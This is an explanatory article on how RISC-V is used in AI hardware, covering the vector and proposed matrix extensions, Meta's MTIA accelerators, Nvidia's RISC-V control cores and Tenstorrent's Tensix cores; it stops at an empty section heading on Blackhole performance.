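# RISC-V in AI accelerators: Tenstorrent, SiFive, Meta's MTIA, Nvidia, and the vector and matrix extensions

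## What is RISC-V, and what do its vector and matrix extensions add?

RISC-V (pronounced "risk-five") is an instruction set, the list of commands that a processor can execute. Each command is a small step, such as adding two numbers, loading a value from memory, or jumping to another point in the program. Compilers translate software into these commands, and software compiled for one instruction set will not run on a processor built for another. Engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, started RISC-V in 2010. RISC-V International, a membership body, now maintains it as an open standard and publishes the current text in the *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library*, which anyone can read.

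The two dominant instruction sets, x86 and Arm, are proprietary. Intel and AMD control x86 and make nearly all x86 chips. The British company Arm charges other firms to use its instruction set or its finished core designs (a core is one processor that fetches and executes instructions, and a chip may hold hundreds). In October 2026 Intel and AMD published a draft of new x86 instructions through a joint body, the x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group. The *ACE v2 / AVX10.3 Architecture Specification* (2026) grants no licence to their intellectual property, so readers may write software for the chips it describes but gain no right to build them. Anyone may build a RISC-V processor without paying for the instruction set, and may add custom instructions, for which the standard reserves room.

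That freedom covers only the instruction set. A core is a circuit design, and its owner can keep it secret or charge for it, as the American company SiFive does with the RISC-V cores it licenses to chip makers. Some designs are also open. *Quadrilatero* (Cammarata, Garofalo and colleagues, 2025) released the source of a small RISC-V matrix unit.

A RISC-V core can serve as a host CPU, a control core, a vector processor or a matrix processor in an AI system. A host CPU runs the operating system and sends work to an AI accelerator, a chip built mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks. This job depends most on existing software, and RISC-V is only now starting to do it in servers. *V Questions with… RISC-V HPC Heavyweights Doug Norton and Dr. Nick Brown* (De Vile, 2026), written for RISC-V International, reports that several vendors have sent server chip designs for manufacture, and that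 Alibaba's research academy ran a 27-billion-parameter language model on a RISC-V CPU with no GPU. A control core sits inside another chip and schedules work, moves data or manages power and security. Most RISC-V cores in AI chips do this job, including those in Nvidia's GPUs. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and a matrix processor multiplies blocks of two matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Vector and matrix processing depend on extensions, which are optional additions to the base instruction set.

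### The vector extension

RISC-V International ratified its vector extension, RVV 1.0, in 2021. As RISC-V International's *"V" Standard Extension for Vector Operations, Version 1.0* sets out, the extension adds 32 vector registers to a core. Three quantities govern how many numbers one instruction handles:

- VLEN is the length of one vector register in bits. The chip's designer chooses it.
- SEW is the width of one element in bits, such as 32. The program sets it.
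- LMUL is the number of registers that the program groups together to act as one.

The largest number of elements per instruction is then VLMAX = LMUL × VLEN / SEW.

A program never needs to know VLEN. It runs a loop:

1. The instruction vsetvl takes the number of elements still to process and returns how many this pass will handle, at most VLMAX.
2. The program loads that many elements, does the arithmetic and stores the results.
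3. It subtracts them from the count and repeats until nothing remains.

With LMUL 1, a loop over 100 32-bit numbers takes seven passes on a chip with 512-bit vector registers (VLEN 512). VLMAX is 16, so six passes process 16 numbers each and the last processes 4. On a chip with VLEN 1,024, VLMAX is 32, so the same compiled program takes three passes of 32 and one of 4. Older vector instructions, such as Intel's AVX-512, specify a fixed width, so code must be rewritten to use wider registers.

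Raising LMUL reduces the number of instructions but does not widen the arithmetic circuits. In *To SIMD or Not to SIMD* (2026), a 128-bit vector unit with LMUL 4 loads 16 numbers with one instruction, which takes four cycles. A higher LMUL also leaves the program fewer register groups. *Efficient Column-Wise N:M Pruning on RISC-V CPU* (2025) gives an example with 256-bit registers and LMUL 8, where one instruction covers 2,048 bits but only four groups are available.

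Portable code does not always run fast. In *Closer in the Gap*, Shi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) compiled six scientific and machine-learning programs for an RVV 1.0 board and found that GCC 15 produced faster code than Clang 21, the other main open-source compiler, on four of them. Compilers also misestimated how long masked operations and loads that skip through memory take. The specification itself generally prevents an operating system from moving a running program with live vector data between cores of different VLEN.

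### Why matrices get their own instructions

Given 16 numbers a₁…a₁₆ and 16 numbers b₁…b₁₆, a vector multiply-add multiplies a₁ by b₁, a₂ by b₂ and so on, and adds each product to a running total. It performs 16 multiply-adds on 32 inputs. An outer product multiplies every a by every b, so it performs 256 on the same inputs. Matrix multiplication needs all 256 products. If the a's are a column of the first matrix and the b's are the matching row of the second, then aᵢ × bⱼ is one term of the result in row i, column j. Repeating this for each column of the first matrix and adding up the terms completes a 16 × 16 block of the result.

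Vector code can produce the same 256 products with 16 instructions, each multiplying all the b's by a single a. Good vector code can keep the multipliers busy. *Great Expectations* (2026) found that SiFive's X280 core and the Chinese company SpacemiT's X100 ran close to their peak when each vector load fed four multiply-adds. But vector code moves a lot of data between the registers and the multipliers. Cammarata and colleagues count four numbers moved for every vector multiply-add: two inputs, the old total and the new one. Their matrix instruction multiplies two 4 × 4 tiles, which takes 64 multiply-adds and moves 64 numbers, or one per multiply-add. A designer can therefore attach four times as many multipliers to the same register wiring.

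All of this assumes that the chip can use each number many times once it has loaded it. It can when a language model processes a prompt, because many tokens (word fragments) pass through the same weights together. When the model generates text for one user, it produces one token at a time, and each weight takes part in one multiplication per token. The second matrix then has a single column, so the outer product of 16 weights with one number gives only 16 products, and memory speed limits how fast the model can run. If a model has 27 billion one-byte weights and uses all of them for every token, memory that delivers 100 gigabytes per second allows fewer than four tokens per second, however many multipliers the chip has. Serving many users at once lets the chip reuse weights again, but adds memory traffic for each user's stored context.

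*SMEPilot* (2026) similarly concludes, from measurements on Arm's equivalent instructions, that more matrix throughput alone will not fully accelerate language-model inference. *Native Block-Quantized Matrix Multiplication and Explicit K/V Residency with Dual-View Access* (Wang, Xiang and Zhang, 2026) simulates custom additions to a RISC-V vector processor. Its instructions for compressed number formats sped up matrix multiplication 51-fold. For the attention step of text generation, the design left the arithmetic on RVV and kept the stored context close to the vector unit, for a 1.45-fold speedup.

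A chip with a matrix unit still needs vector instructions, because neural networks also compute exponentials, averages and other operations that are not matrix products. In a talk summarised in *RISC-V Extensions for AI* (Nenni, 2025), SiFive architect John Simpson said that Meta's Llama 3 70B model computes 5.12 billion exponentials to read a prompt of a thousand tokens. If a chip speeds up only the matrix products, these other operations become the bottleneck.

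### IME, VME, AME and Zvbdot

At 32 bits each, the 256 results of the outer product fill one kilobyte, half the capacity of the vector registers on a chip with VLEN 512. RISC-V International's working groups differ mainly over where to store these results. In the table, A and B are the input matrices and C is the result. The last column follows Simpson's talk.

| Extension | A and B | C | Main cost | Suits |
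|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zvbdot (batch dot product) | Vector registers | Vector registers | Little; no new storage | Generating text for one user |
| IME (Integrated Matrix Extension) | Vector registers | Vector registers | Results compete with inputs for space | Small, low-power devices |
| VME (Vector Matrix Extension) | Vector registers | Separate accumulators | Accumulators grow with the square of VLEN | High throughput beside a vector unit |
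| AME (Attached Matrix Extension) | Separate storage | Separate storage | Own registers and paths to memory | Highest peak throughput |

RISC-V International's *Charter* for IME sets a target of more than twice the speed of vector code, with programs that run across different vector lengths. The draft submitted in *Integrated matrix extension* (Moreira, 2026) adds no new storage, so its results take up vector registers. A parameter λ sets the shape of the tiles, and the result occupies VLEN / (SEW × λ²) registers. With VLEN 512 and 32-bit numbers, λ = 4 makes each register a 4 × 4 tile, and one instruction does 64 multiply-adds, with a result that fits in one register. With λ = 2, one instruction does 128 multiply-adds and the result takes four registers. The full outer product, λ = 1, would take sixteen.

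VME removes that constraint by placing accumulators next to the multipliers, so software can keep several result tiles open at once. *Tiling Support in SiFive's AI/ML Software Stack for RISC-V Vector-Matrix Extension* (Nenni, 2025) describes how this reduces loads. Loading two tiles of A and two of B gives four products, so each product takes one load instead of the two needed with a single open tile. But an accumulator with 32-bit elements for the full outer product grows from 1 kilobyte at VLEN 512 to 64 kilobytes at VLEN 4,096. Intel and AMD chose the same split for x86 in the x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group's *AI Compute Extensions (ACE) Specification* (2026), with inputs in the existing vector registers and results in new tile registers.

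AME has its own registers and instructions, separate from RVV's. T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, proposed a version with four registers for input tiles, four for results, and dedicated instructions to load and store them. *AME-PIM* (2026) builds on that version. A chip can have AME without RVV, but then AME must supply its own element-by-element operations.

Zvbdot is the most modest of the four. One instruction computes the dot products of one vector with eight others. At VLEN 1,024, with 8-bit inputs and 32-bit results, it performs 1,024 multiply-adds and writes back only 256 bits. Because it reads far more data than it writes, it suits the matrix-vector products of single-user generation, though it cannot remove the memory limit.

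### How large is the gain?

de Limas Santana, Armejach Sanosa and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Instruction Set Architecture for Efficient GEMMs*, compared plain RVV with a matrix extension of their own that, like IME, keeps its tiles in vector registers. They simulated a processor with 8,192-bit registers and gave every design the same peak, 1,024 billion operations per second. The workload was 75 layers from image-recognition networks and 18 matrix multiplications from transformers, the architecture behind language models. On average the extension ran 2.3 times as fast as RVV when it used the ordinary vector units, and 2.67 times as fast with a dedicated grid of multipliers. Their simulator had earlier matched a real Intel chip's matrix unit with a median error of 5%.

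Much of that gain comes from narrow matrices. An 8,192-bit register holds 256 numbers, and a matrix with 32 columns or fewer leaves most of it empty, so RVV reached only about 6% of peak on these matrices, while the two versions of the extension reached 29% and 40%. The speed advantage can disappear when the vectors are shorter and the matrix dimensions suit them. When Cammarata and colleagues multiplied 64 × 64 matrices, their matrix unit took about as long as a vector core with 512-bit registers and the same number of multipliers. The matrix unit had 58% better area efficiency and used 6% less energy, counting only registers and arithmetic units. It was 3.87 times as fast as a vector core with the same register bandwidth, because it could feed four times as many multipliers.

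The gain from matrix instructions looks larger in figures from chips on sale. Martínez, Castelló and colleagues (2025), in *The Cambrian Explosion of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication for Quantized Deep Learning Inference*, measured SpacemiT's K1 at 406 billion operations per second with the company's own matrix instruction and 26.5 billion with RVV. But the first figure is for 8-bit integers and the second is for 32-bit floating-point numbers. The narrower numbers alone would account for roughly a factor of four in this 15-fold difference, which leaves a little under four for the matrix instruction.

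### Where the standards stand

A RISC-V specification is developed, stabilised and then frozen, after which it changes only to fix critical faults. It then goes through a 30-day public review and votes by the technical steering committee and the board, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development*. None of the matrix extensions has a recorded freeze.

AME looked close to agreement in September 2025, when its group approved a package of instructions by 17 votes to 1 with one abstention. In December, the group recalled a vote on data types to look for a more flexible framework, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*. According to the same log, the architecture committee approved the Zvbdot instructions, by then renamed Zvbdota, in November 2025, and the steering committee approved the VME group's charter, which only starts the group's work, on 24 February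 2026. The IME group reviewed and revised its draft during March and April 2026. In May, *add experimental Zvvfmm MC support* (imkiva, 2026) proposed support for part of that draft in the LLVM compiler, based on a release dated 4 May. The patch labels the extensions "still experimental as they haven't been ratified yet".

In July 2026 the steering committee voted 22 to 0, with one abstention, to give the AME group another year. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status*, which runs to August 2026, lists no vote that year to freeze or ratify IME, VME, AME or Zvbdot. In November, *Investigating ET-SoC-1 Vector and Parallel Performance with sGEMM* (Neale and Brown, 2026) still described several active efforts to develop matrix extensions, with AME and IME the most mature. On this evidence, RISC-V has no ratified matrix standard in late 2026, though it does have a ratified vector standard. A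 smaller extension, Zvdot4a8i, adds short dot products of 8-bit integers. In *RISC-V Vector Is Expanding*, fprox expected it to be ratified before any of the matrix designs.

### Will the software fragment?

SpacemiT, T-Head and SiFive have not waited for a standard, and each have their own matrix instructions, with different tile shapes and registers. Meta and Nvidia also use custom extensions inside their chips. The accelerator that Esperanto designed departs further from the standard. Its vector instructions do not follow RVV, and Neale and Brown explain that a program runs its matrix operations by writing command words to control registers instead of using matrix instructions. Because of these differences, code tuned for one of these chips has to be rewritten for another.

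The standards could add to the problem. At the steering committee's meeting of February 2026, Guy Lemieux, who represents individual and community members, warned that IME and VME were similar enough to split the software between them. According to the minutes, RISC-V International's *2026-02-04 TSC Meeting* (2026), the reply was that VME's accumulators allow speeds that IME cannot reach, and that a merger would delay work already behind schedule. The committee did not accept a proposal to require the VME group to analyse whether the two could converge, and members disagreed on whether one compiled program could serve both. A reviewer of the IME draft also noted that its encoding of signed and unsigned numbers appeared to be the reverse of VME's.

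Defenders of RISC-V's current approach point to profiles and libraries. A profile is a fixed list of extensions that a processor must have, so that one program can run on chips from many makers. RVA23, the current profile for application processors, requires RVV, so software can rely on vector instructions on any chip that follows it. But a profile can require only extensions that RISC-V International has ratified, and RVA23 includes no matrix extension.

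The argument from libraries is better. According to Nenni, Simpson argues that AI software calls only a handful of matrix-multiplication routines, so someone can rewrite those for each chip and leave the rest alone. SiFive does this with IREE, an open-source compiler that takes a model written in a framework such as PyTorch and breaks it into tiles of the right size. SiFive has a stake in the answer because it sells a VME-style engine, but the reasoning holds for accelerators whose vendor supplies the whole compiler, where the duplicated effort falls on the vendors. It holds less well for host CPUs, because operating-system distributors want to ship a single compiled program that runs on every chip. Even with a library, data may need converting, because matrix instructions operate on data packed into tiles, while the surrounding program usually stores it in ordinary rows. *SMEPilot* found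 that with Arm's matrix instructions, this conversion can erase much of the gain from a faster routine.

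## What do RISC-V cores do inside Meta's and Nvidia's chips?

Meta designs AI accelerators, called Meta Training and Inference Accelerators (MTIA), for its own data centres. Nvidia sells GPUs to other companies, including Meta. Both put many RISC-V cores on each chip, but other circuits do nearly all the arithmetic.

Meta began the MTIA project in 2020. Joshi's *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* recounts that the first chip combined RISC-V cores with fixed-function units, circuits that each do one kind of operation, and that Meta decided not to use it widely. Meta did deploy its successor, MTIA 2i, at scale. Coburn, Tang and colleagues described it in *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* at ISCA, a computer architecture conference, in 2025. The chip mostly runs recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram.

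### One matrix multiplication on MTIA 2i

MTIA 2i has 64 processing elements (PEs) in an 8 × 8 grid. Each PE contains two RISC-V cores, 384 kilobytes of local memory and several fixed-function units. A separate four-core RISC-V processor, the Control Core, coordinates the grid. A matrix multiplication runs as follows:

1. The Control Core sends a description of the job to the PEs, which can start in under a microsecond.
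2. In each PE, the RISC-V cores run the program for that PE's share of the work. They issue custom instructions to fetch a block of data or multiply two blocks, and they carry on without waiting for the result.
3. The Command Processor, a fixed circuit, holds each instruction until its data is ready. It marks how far each buffer in local memory has filled, so that no unit reads data that another has yet to write.
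4. The Fabric Interface copies blocks of both matrices into local memory from memory elsewhere on the chip or outside it.
5. The Dot Product Engine stores one block and streams the other past it, multiplying as it goes.
6. The Reduction Engine adds up the partial results and can pass them to a neighbouring PE.
7. The SIMD Engine applies whatever function follows the multiplication, and the Fabric Interface copies the finished block out.

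Several blocks can be at different stages at once. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that makes the buffers several blocks deep where space allows, so the cores can issue commands well ahead of the units that execute them.

The RISC-V cores perform none of the multiplications in this sequence. One core in each PE has the standard vector extension, with 512-bit registers, so it could multiply matrices, but slowly. Coburn and colleagues give a 16-bit peak of 2.8 TFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second) for all the chip's vector cores and 177 TFLOPS for its Dot Product Engines, about 63 times as much. In a single PE, the vector core peaks at 32 operations per clock cycle and the Dot Product Engine at roughly 2,000. The SIMD Engines add another 5.5 TFLOPS, so the RISC-V vector cores account for about 1.5% of the chip's peak 16-bit arithmetic.

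### Why the cores still matter

The multipliers sit idle when the cores don't issue commands fast enough. This happened with Meta's first programs for MTIA 2i. The chip has more than three times the peak arithmetic throughput of the first MTIA, so it finishes each command sooner, and the scalar cores could not issue the next ones in time, especially when the matrices were small.

Meta addressed this by making each command do more. New custom instructions move on to the next block automatically inside a loop and avoid writing the same settings to registers twice. With these instructions, the chip exceeds 92% of its peak when it multiplies matrices with about 2,000 rows and columns. Recommendation models also look up many rows in very large tables, where a row might represent a user or an advertisement. For these lookups, one new instruction computes the memory address from a row number, and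 another can sum as many as 128 rows, up from 32. Zhu and colleagues explain that both cores in a PE can issue commands for the same reason. Their compiler divides the commands between the two cores, accounting for the time one of them spends on vector instructions.

The cores also run operations that the fixed-function units do not support. Designers settle a chip's circuits long before it enters service, and Meta's models changed in the meantime. Newer ones use jagged tensors, tables whose rows differ in length. The SIMD Engine's limited instruction set makes such data awkward to process, so Coburn and colleagues turned to the RISC-V vector cores. HSTU, a Meta model that treats a user's history as a sequence, needs a correction based on positions and timestamps. Vector instructions can calculate where the entries for this correction lie in a table and fetch them, and Meta also adapted the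 SIMD Engine's lookup tables to help fetch them.

New models applied LayerNorm and SoftMax, two familiar operations that rescale rows of numbers, to data of different shapes. LayerNorm takes three steps and SoftMax takes five. Simple versions were easy to write but slow. The fast versions split the steps between the fixed-function units and the vector core, and balance the work of issuing commands across both RISC-V cores.

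Zhu and colleagues divide the work the same way in their compiler for Triton, a Python-like language for writing GPU programs. The compiler assigns an operation to a fixed-function unit if it can, and otherwise to a RISC-V core, which supports more operations and number formats but runs them more slowly. Regular memory accesses go to the data-transfer unit, while irregular ones become individual loads and stores on the RISC-V cores. When Meta moved 16 Triton programs from GPUs to MTIA 2i, 11 worked directly and ran fast enough to use.

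Meta can change the Control Core's firmware after installing the chip. In a 2024 stress test, about 1% of the servers tested lost contact with an MTIA chip. The Control Core was waiting to read host memory, that read was stuck behind earlier transfers, and those transfers were waiting for the Control Core. Meta broke the deadlock with a firmware update that moved the data into the chip's own memory. Any programmable controller would have allowed this fix, and the first MTIA used an Arm core in the same role. RISC-V's room for custom instructions matters more inside the PEs, where the cores use them to control all the other units.

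### What MTIA 2i saved, and where it fell short

Coburn and colleagues report that MTIA 2i cut the total cost of ownership (buying and running the hardware) by an average of 44% compared with GPUs. That average covers the models Meta had launched on the chip, and Meta could leave unsuitable models on GPUs. Good results also took a lot of tuning. One of Meta's five most important recommendation models began at half the GPU's performance for the same cost and reached 1.8 times the GPU's performance after eight months of changes to the model and its software.

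Across nine production models, MTIA 2i delivered 1.33 to 2.1 times the GPU's performance for the same cost. For the same power, it delivered 0.8 to 1.21 times as much and was behind on four of the nine models. The saving therefore comes mainly from cheaper hardware. MTIA 2i uses LPDDR, a low-power type of memory, instead of the faster and more expensive HBM found on large GPUs, and compensates with 256 megabytes of fast shared memory on the chip. A server with 24 of these chips roughly matches Meta's server with eight GPUs. None of this depends on the instruction set, and Meta did not test the same design with other cores, so the 44% saving is not a measure of what RISC-V saves.

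The cheaper memory made the chip a poor fit for language models. In a test with Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, MTIA 2i processed the prompt within the 600 milliseconds allowed but missed the target of 60 milliseconds for each further token. Memory speed alone can account for the miss. At two bytes per weight, the model occupies about 14 gigabytes, and the chip's LPDDR delivers 205 gigabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes about 68 milliseconds, no matter how fast the RISC-V cores are.

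### From MTIA 300 to MTIA 500

Meta's newer chips use HBM. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) describes four generations and renames MTIA 2i as MTIA 200. The table shows the MTIA 400 bandwidth that Meta presented at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. The bandwidths of the MTIA 300, 450 and 500 are calculated from Meta's ratios between generations.

| Chip | Main use | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Latest status from Meta |
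|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 200 (2i) | Running recommendation models | 0.2 | Deployed at scale |
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | about 6.2 | In production |
| MTIA 400 | Generative AI and recommendation | 9.4 | Lab tests finished by March 2026 |
| MTIA 450 | Running generative AI models | about 19 | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Running generative AI models | about 28 | Mass deployment planned for 2027 |

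Each PE in MTIA 300 has two RISC-V vector cores, where MTIA 2i had one vector and one scalar core. The chip also uses RISC-V cores for a new purpose. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) presents the chip as Meta's first for training, with network interfaces inside the chip package. Training spreads a model over many accelerators, which must repeatedly exchange data or add up their results in operations called collectives. On a GPU, collectives usually run on some of the cores that do the training arithmetic.

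MTIA 300 instead has 16 message engines, each with its own RISC-V core, beside a grid of 72 PEs. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. The host CPU prepares a complete list of the transfers and additions in a collective, including which must wait for others. The chip's control core passes parts of the list to the message engines. Each engine's RISC-V core works through its part and sends every operation that is ready either to a network interface or to a circuit near the memory that copies and adds data. As in the PEs, the RISC-V cores direct the work and fixed circuits carry it out. Together, the PEs and message engines contain 160 RISC-V cores.

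To test the separation, Bland and colleagues kept the whole grid busy with a large matrix multiplication on each of 16 accelerators while 100 collectives ran one after another. The multiplication slowed by about 0.5%, which they attribute to the network interfaces and the grid sharing the same memory. Meta says GPUs can lose over 20% in the same situation. It also reports that communication for a 150-billion-parameter recommendation model took 3.9 times less time on 40 accelerators than on an equivalent GPU cluster.

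MTIA 300's advantage in communication comes partly from its message engines. Bland and colleagues use a comparison with Nvidia's H100 GPU from a companion paper that Meta's MTIA team presented at ISCA in 2026. They attribute the biggest gains, which came with 16 or more accelerators or messages over 16 megabytes, to faster links and a larger group of directly connected chips. The H100 tends to be faster for small messages.

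Directing work through extra cores takes time. The control core takes 2.9 microseconds to dispatch a collective, and the message engine's core takes 1.1 microseconds for even a minimal one. This delay hardly matters in training, where transfers are large and overlap with computation. But a chip that generates text exchanges small messages and often has to wait for them, so Meta also wrote versions of the collectives in which the processing elements send requests straight to the network interfaces. These complete a small exchange in under 6 microseconds.

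MTIA 400 has the same arrangement on a larger scale. According to ServeTheHome's *Meta's MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the chip joins two compute chiplets (separate pieces of silicon in one package), each with an 8 × 6 grid of PEs plus a spare row. Every PE still has two RISC-V cores, which Meta describes as suited to general-purpose vector operations, and every message engine has one. The chip peaks at 12,000 TFLOPS with 4-bit numbers. Its memory is 46 times as fast as MTIA 2i's, so reading the 14 gigabytes of Llama2-7B would take about 1.5 milliseconds instead of 68.

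On MTIA 2i, Meta had to split SoftMax between the RISC-V vector cores and other units. MTIA 450 will add dedicated hardware to relieve bottlenecks in SoftMax and in attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. The change suggests that the vector cores are most useful for new or rare operations, and that Meta builds a circuit for an operation once that operation takes up enough of the running time.

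By March 2026, Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, and the newest in production was MTIA 300. In July, *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that another MTIA chip would enter production in September. In mid-September, *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (The News International, 2026) reported that Meta was testing MTIA 450 under the name Arke. MTIA 450 and MTIA 500 therefore remain plans in late 2026.

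### Nvidia's control cores

Nvidia's GPUs long relied on Falcon, a small 32-bit controller that the company designed itself. Nvidia estimates that it shipped about 3 billion of them over ten years. It needed a 64-bit replacement and chose RISC-V in 2016 after comparing the alternatives. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025) reports these figures from a talk by Frans Sijstermans, a vice president at Nvidia.

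A typical Nvidia chip now contains between 10 and 40 RISC-V cores. Nvidia calculates from its chip sales that it shipped over a billion cores in 2024, which corresponds to between 25 million and 100 million chips. The total is a poor measure of AI computing, because the cores manage tasks such as video decoding, displays, memory, power and security, which gaming GPUs also need.

Nvidia builds these controllers from a common subsystem called Peregrine. Designers choose a 32-bit or 64-bit core, add the extensions the task requires, and reuse the same basic software for more than 30 jobs. Some of the extensions are Nvidia's own. One uses 2-kilobyte memory pages, which made older Nvidia software run 50% faster. Another, pointer masking, helps with safety and security. Nvidia submitted it to RISC-V International, which adopted it into the standard.

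The most prominent of these controllers is the GPU System Processor, a 64-bit RISC-V processor that manages the whole GPU. Driver software on the host CPU sends it high-level requests, which it translates into register settings, so the driver doesn't have to set individual control registers itself. The processor also lets several virtual machines share one GPU. A small piece of software called a separation kernel keeps their partitions apart, while a resource manager divides the GPU's time among them. This isolation supports confidential computing, in which a customer can use a GPU without interference from the cloud provider's software.

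None of these cores runs the customer's AI model. Developers use Nvidia's CUDA software to write GPU programs, called kernels, which run on the GPU's own parallel processors. Those processors use Nvidia's proprietary instruction set, not RISC-V.

In another Nvidia product, the Deep Learning Accelerator, a RISC-V core does some of the arithmetic. The accelerator runs trained neural networks and is included in some of Nvidia's systems-on-chip, which combine a CPU and other processors on one piece of silicon. It has a 32-bit RISC-V control core and a RISC-V vector core with a 1,024-bit vector unit. The vector core runs most of the network layers that are not matrix multiplications, and a separate convolution engine handles the matrix multiplication. The vector cores in Meta's PEs do a similar job, but they share it with MTIA's SIMD Engine, which also handles common vector operations.

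### RISC-V host CPUs for Nvidia GPUs

A GPU server also needs a host CPU. CUDA supports x86 and Arm hosts, and Nvidia announced in July 2025 that it would add support for RISC-V hosts. This would not change what runs on the GPU.

RISC-V International's *NVIDIA on RVA23* (2025) calls the announcement a technology disclosure, not a product launch. Nvidia had considered the move in 2022, but RISC-V was not mature enough then. Sijstermans said the company would not have gone ahead without the RVA23 profile. His team was still short of suitable test hardware and had to rely on virtual machines. He used the announcement to urge manufacturers to build RISC-V server CPUs.

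At Hot Chips in August 2026, Nvidia described what those CPUs need, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA RISC-V for NVIDIA GPUs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). They must comply with RVA23. Further RISC-V specifications cover how a server starts up and how the operating system finds its hardware. Some of these are recent. ACPI, the interface that servers commonly use to describe their hardware to the operating system, gained RISC-V support only in May 2025.

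CUDA adds two requirements for PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its GPUs. The first is coherence, which means the hardware makes sure that a GPU receives the current version of any data. A CPU keeps copies of recently used data in its caches, and these can differ from main memory. Without coherent PCIe hardware, software has to clear the relevant parts of the cache repeatedly, which adds delay. The second requirement is that one GPU must be able to write directly into another's memory, without first placing a copy in the host's memory.

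NVLink Fusion is Nvidia's programme for connecting other companies' chips to its systems through NVLink, its high-speed link. A CPU in the programme must include an NVLink interface that lets it share a single memory space with the GPU, provide around 88 PCIe lanes, and support Nvidia's software for networking and for communication between GPUs. Nvidia named SiFive as its RISC-V partner in the programme. ServeTheHome estimates that wider deployment of RISC-V server processors is perhaps two hardware generations away.

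## How do Tenstorrent, SiFive and Esperanto build AI products on RISC-V?

RISC-V is central to the products of Tenstorrent, SiFive and Esperanto, whereas Meta and Nvidia use RISC-V cores as parts of their own chips. Tenstorrent sells chips and complete machines, and it licenses designs that other firms build into their own chips. SiFive sells only designs. Esperanto designed a chip on which more than a thousand small RISC-V cores do the arithmetic themselves.

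### Inside a Tensix core

Tenstorrent's current chip, Blackhole, is a grid of identical units that the company calls Tensix cores. Each one contains several processors. Tenstorrent's programming guide lists five small RISC-V cores, a matrix engine, a vector engine and 1.5 megabytes of shared memory. The small cores, or "baby cores", are 32-bit, run no operating system and have no floating-point arithmetic. In a matrix multiplication, each has one job:

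1. The first copies tiles, usually blocks of 32 × 32 numbers, into the shared memory from the chip's external memory or from another Tensix core.
2. The second directs a circuit that loads the tiles into the registers of the arithmetic engines.
3. The third issues instructions to the matrix and vector engines.
4. The fourth directs a circuit that writes the results back to the shared memory.
5. The fifth sends the results on to external memory or to another Tensix core.

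Queues of tiles connect the stages, so the next tile can arrive while the engines work on the current one. On a Tensix core, the programs on the baby cores check the queues and wait. Meta's MTIA 2i works similarly, but a fixed circuit holds each instruction until its data is ready.

In *Libtt*, which describes a compiler and runtime for Tenstorrent chips, Moritz and Dong (2026) write that the baby cores perform none of a model's arithmetic. The matrix engine can start one instruction every clock cycle, and each instruction multiplies an 8 × 16 block by a 16 × 16 block, which takes 2,048 multiply-adds. Multiplying two full tiles therefore takes 16 instructions. The vector engine handles functions such as SoftMax, at 32 values per instruction. The baby cores do make some decisions that depend on the data. For example, Moritz and Dong use the baby cores to find the highest-scoring experts in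 models that send each token to a few "expert" blocks of weights.

Blackhole's "768 RISC-V cores" are therefore mostly controllers. The full design has 140 Tensix cores, which contain 700 baby cores. Another 52 baby cores sit beside the memory and Ethernet controllers, and the remaining 16 cores are larger. According to xpu.pub's *Hot Chips 2024 Roundup* (2024), the baby cores take up a low single-digit percentage of the chip's area. Programs can use fewer than 140 Tensix cores. Moritz and Dong count 120 on a chip and say the runtime makes 110 available to programs, while the device in *Annotation-Driven Migration of CUDA Programs to Tenstorrent Blackhole* (2026) had 130 available.

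SiFive designed the 16 larger cores. Tenstorrent licensed SiFive's X280, a 64-bit core with 512-bit vector registers, in 2021, and the announcement published by TechPowerUp describes combining the X280 with Tensix cores. The larger cores can run Linux, so Blackhole could in principle work without a separate host CPU. But Tenstorrent sells Blackhole on cards that plug into an ordinary computer, and the four-chip workstation that Moritz and Dong used has an AMD host processor. *Introduction to Tenstorrent*, a presentation by one of the company's engineers (Vartanians, 2026), also recommends the larger cores for conditional code, which would take longer if the chip had to communicate with a host.

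### Keller's case for open hardware

Ljubisa Bajic, Milos Trajkovic and Ivan Hamer founded Tenstorrent in Toronto in 2016. Jim Keller, who had designed processors at AMD, Apple, Tesla and Intel, was an early investor. He became chief technology officer in January 2021 and chief executive in January 2023.

Tenstorrent wanted a CPU on the same chip as its AI processor and approached Arm first, Keller told Prickett Morgan in a 2023 interview, *Unleashing An Open Source Torrent On CPUs And AI Engines*. By Keller's account, Arm's licence cost too much and Arm did not want to modify its design. Tenstorrent then began developing its own high-end RISC-V CPU, and other companies asked to license it separately. That CPU, Ascalon, became available in December 2025, and another version, Ascalon S, followed in June 2026.

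His argument for openness is partly about price. He said Nvidia's high margins create an opening for competitors, and a company that licenses a design can own its chip instead of paying another firm's margin. He also said twenty AI chip companies might each have 50 people spend two years building the same thing, whereas with an open design they could build on each other's work.

Tenstorrent has only partly followed this argument. It publishes its AI software, from the compiler down to the code on the baby cores, and has released the circuit design of a RISC-V vector unit. But Keller said in 2023 that the AI processor's hardware contained too many proprietary details to release, though he hoped to publish a simplified version. Customers can change the software freely but need a licence to build a Tensix core.

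Keller's case for low prices depends more on memory than on RISC-V. Blackhole uses GDDR6, the kind of memory found on graphics cards, instead of HBM. HBM needs an expensive layer of silicon to connect it to the processor, and Keller said the HBM in Nvidia's H100 was worth more than the GPU silicon. He argued that Tenstorrent's chips need less memory bandwidth because their cores pass intermediate results directly to one another. The chips also have Ethernet ports, so customers can connect them without buying separate switches. In 2023 he aimed to train models for a fifth to a tenth of the cost of comparable GPU systems.

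### How fast is Blackhole?

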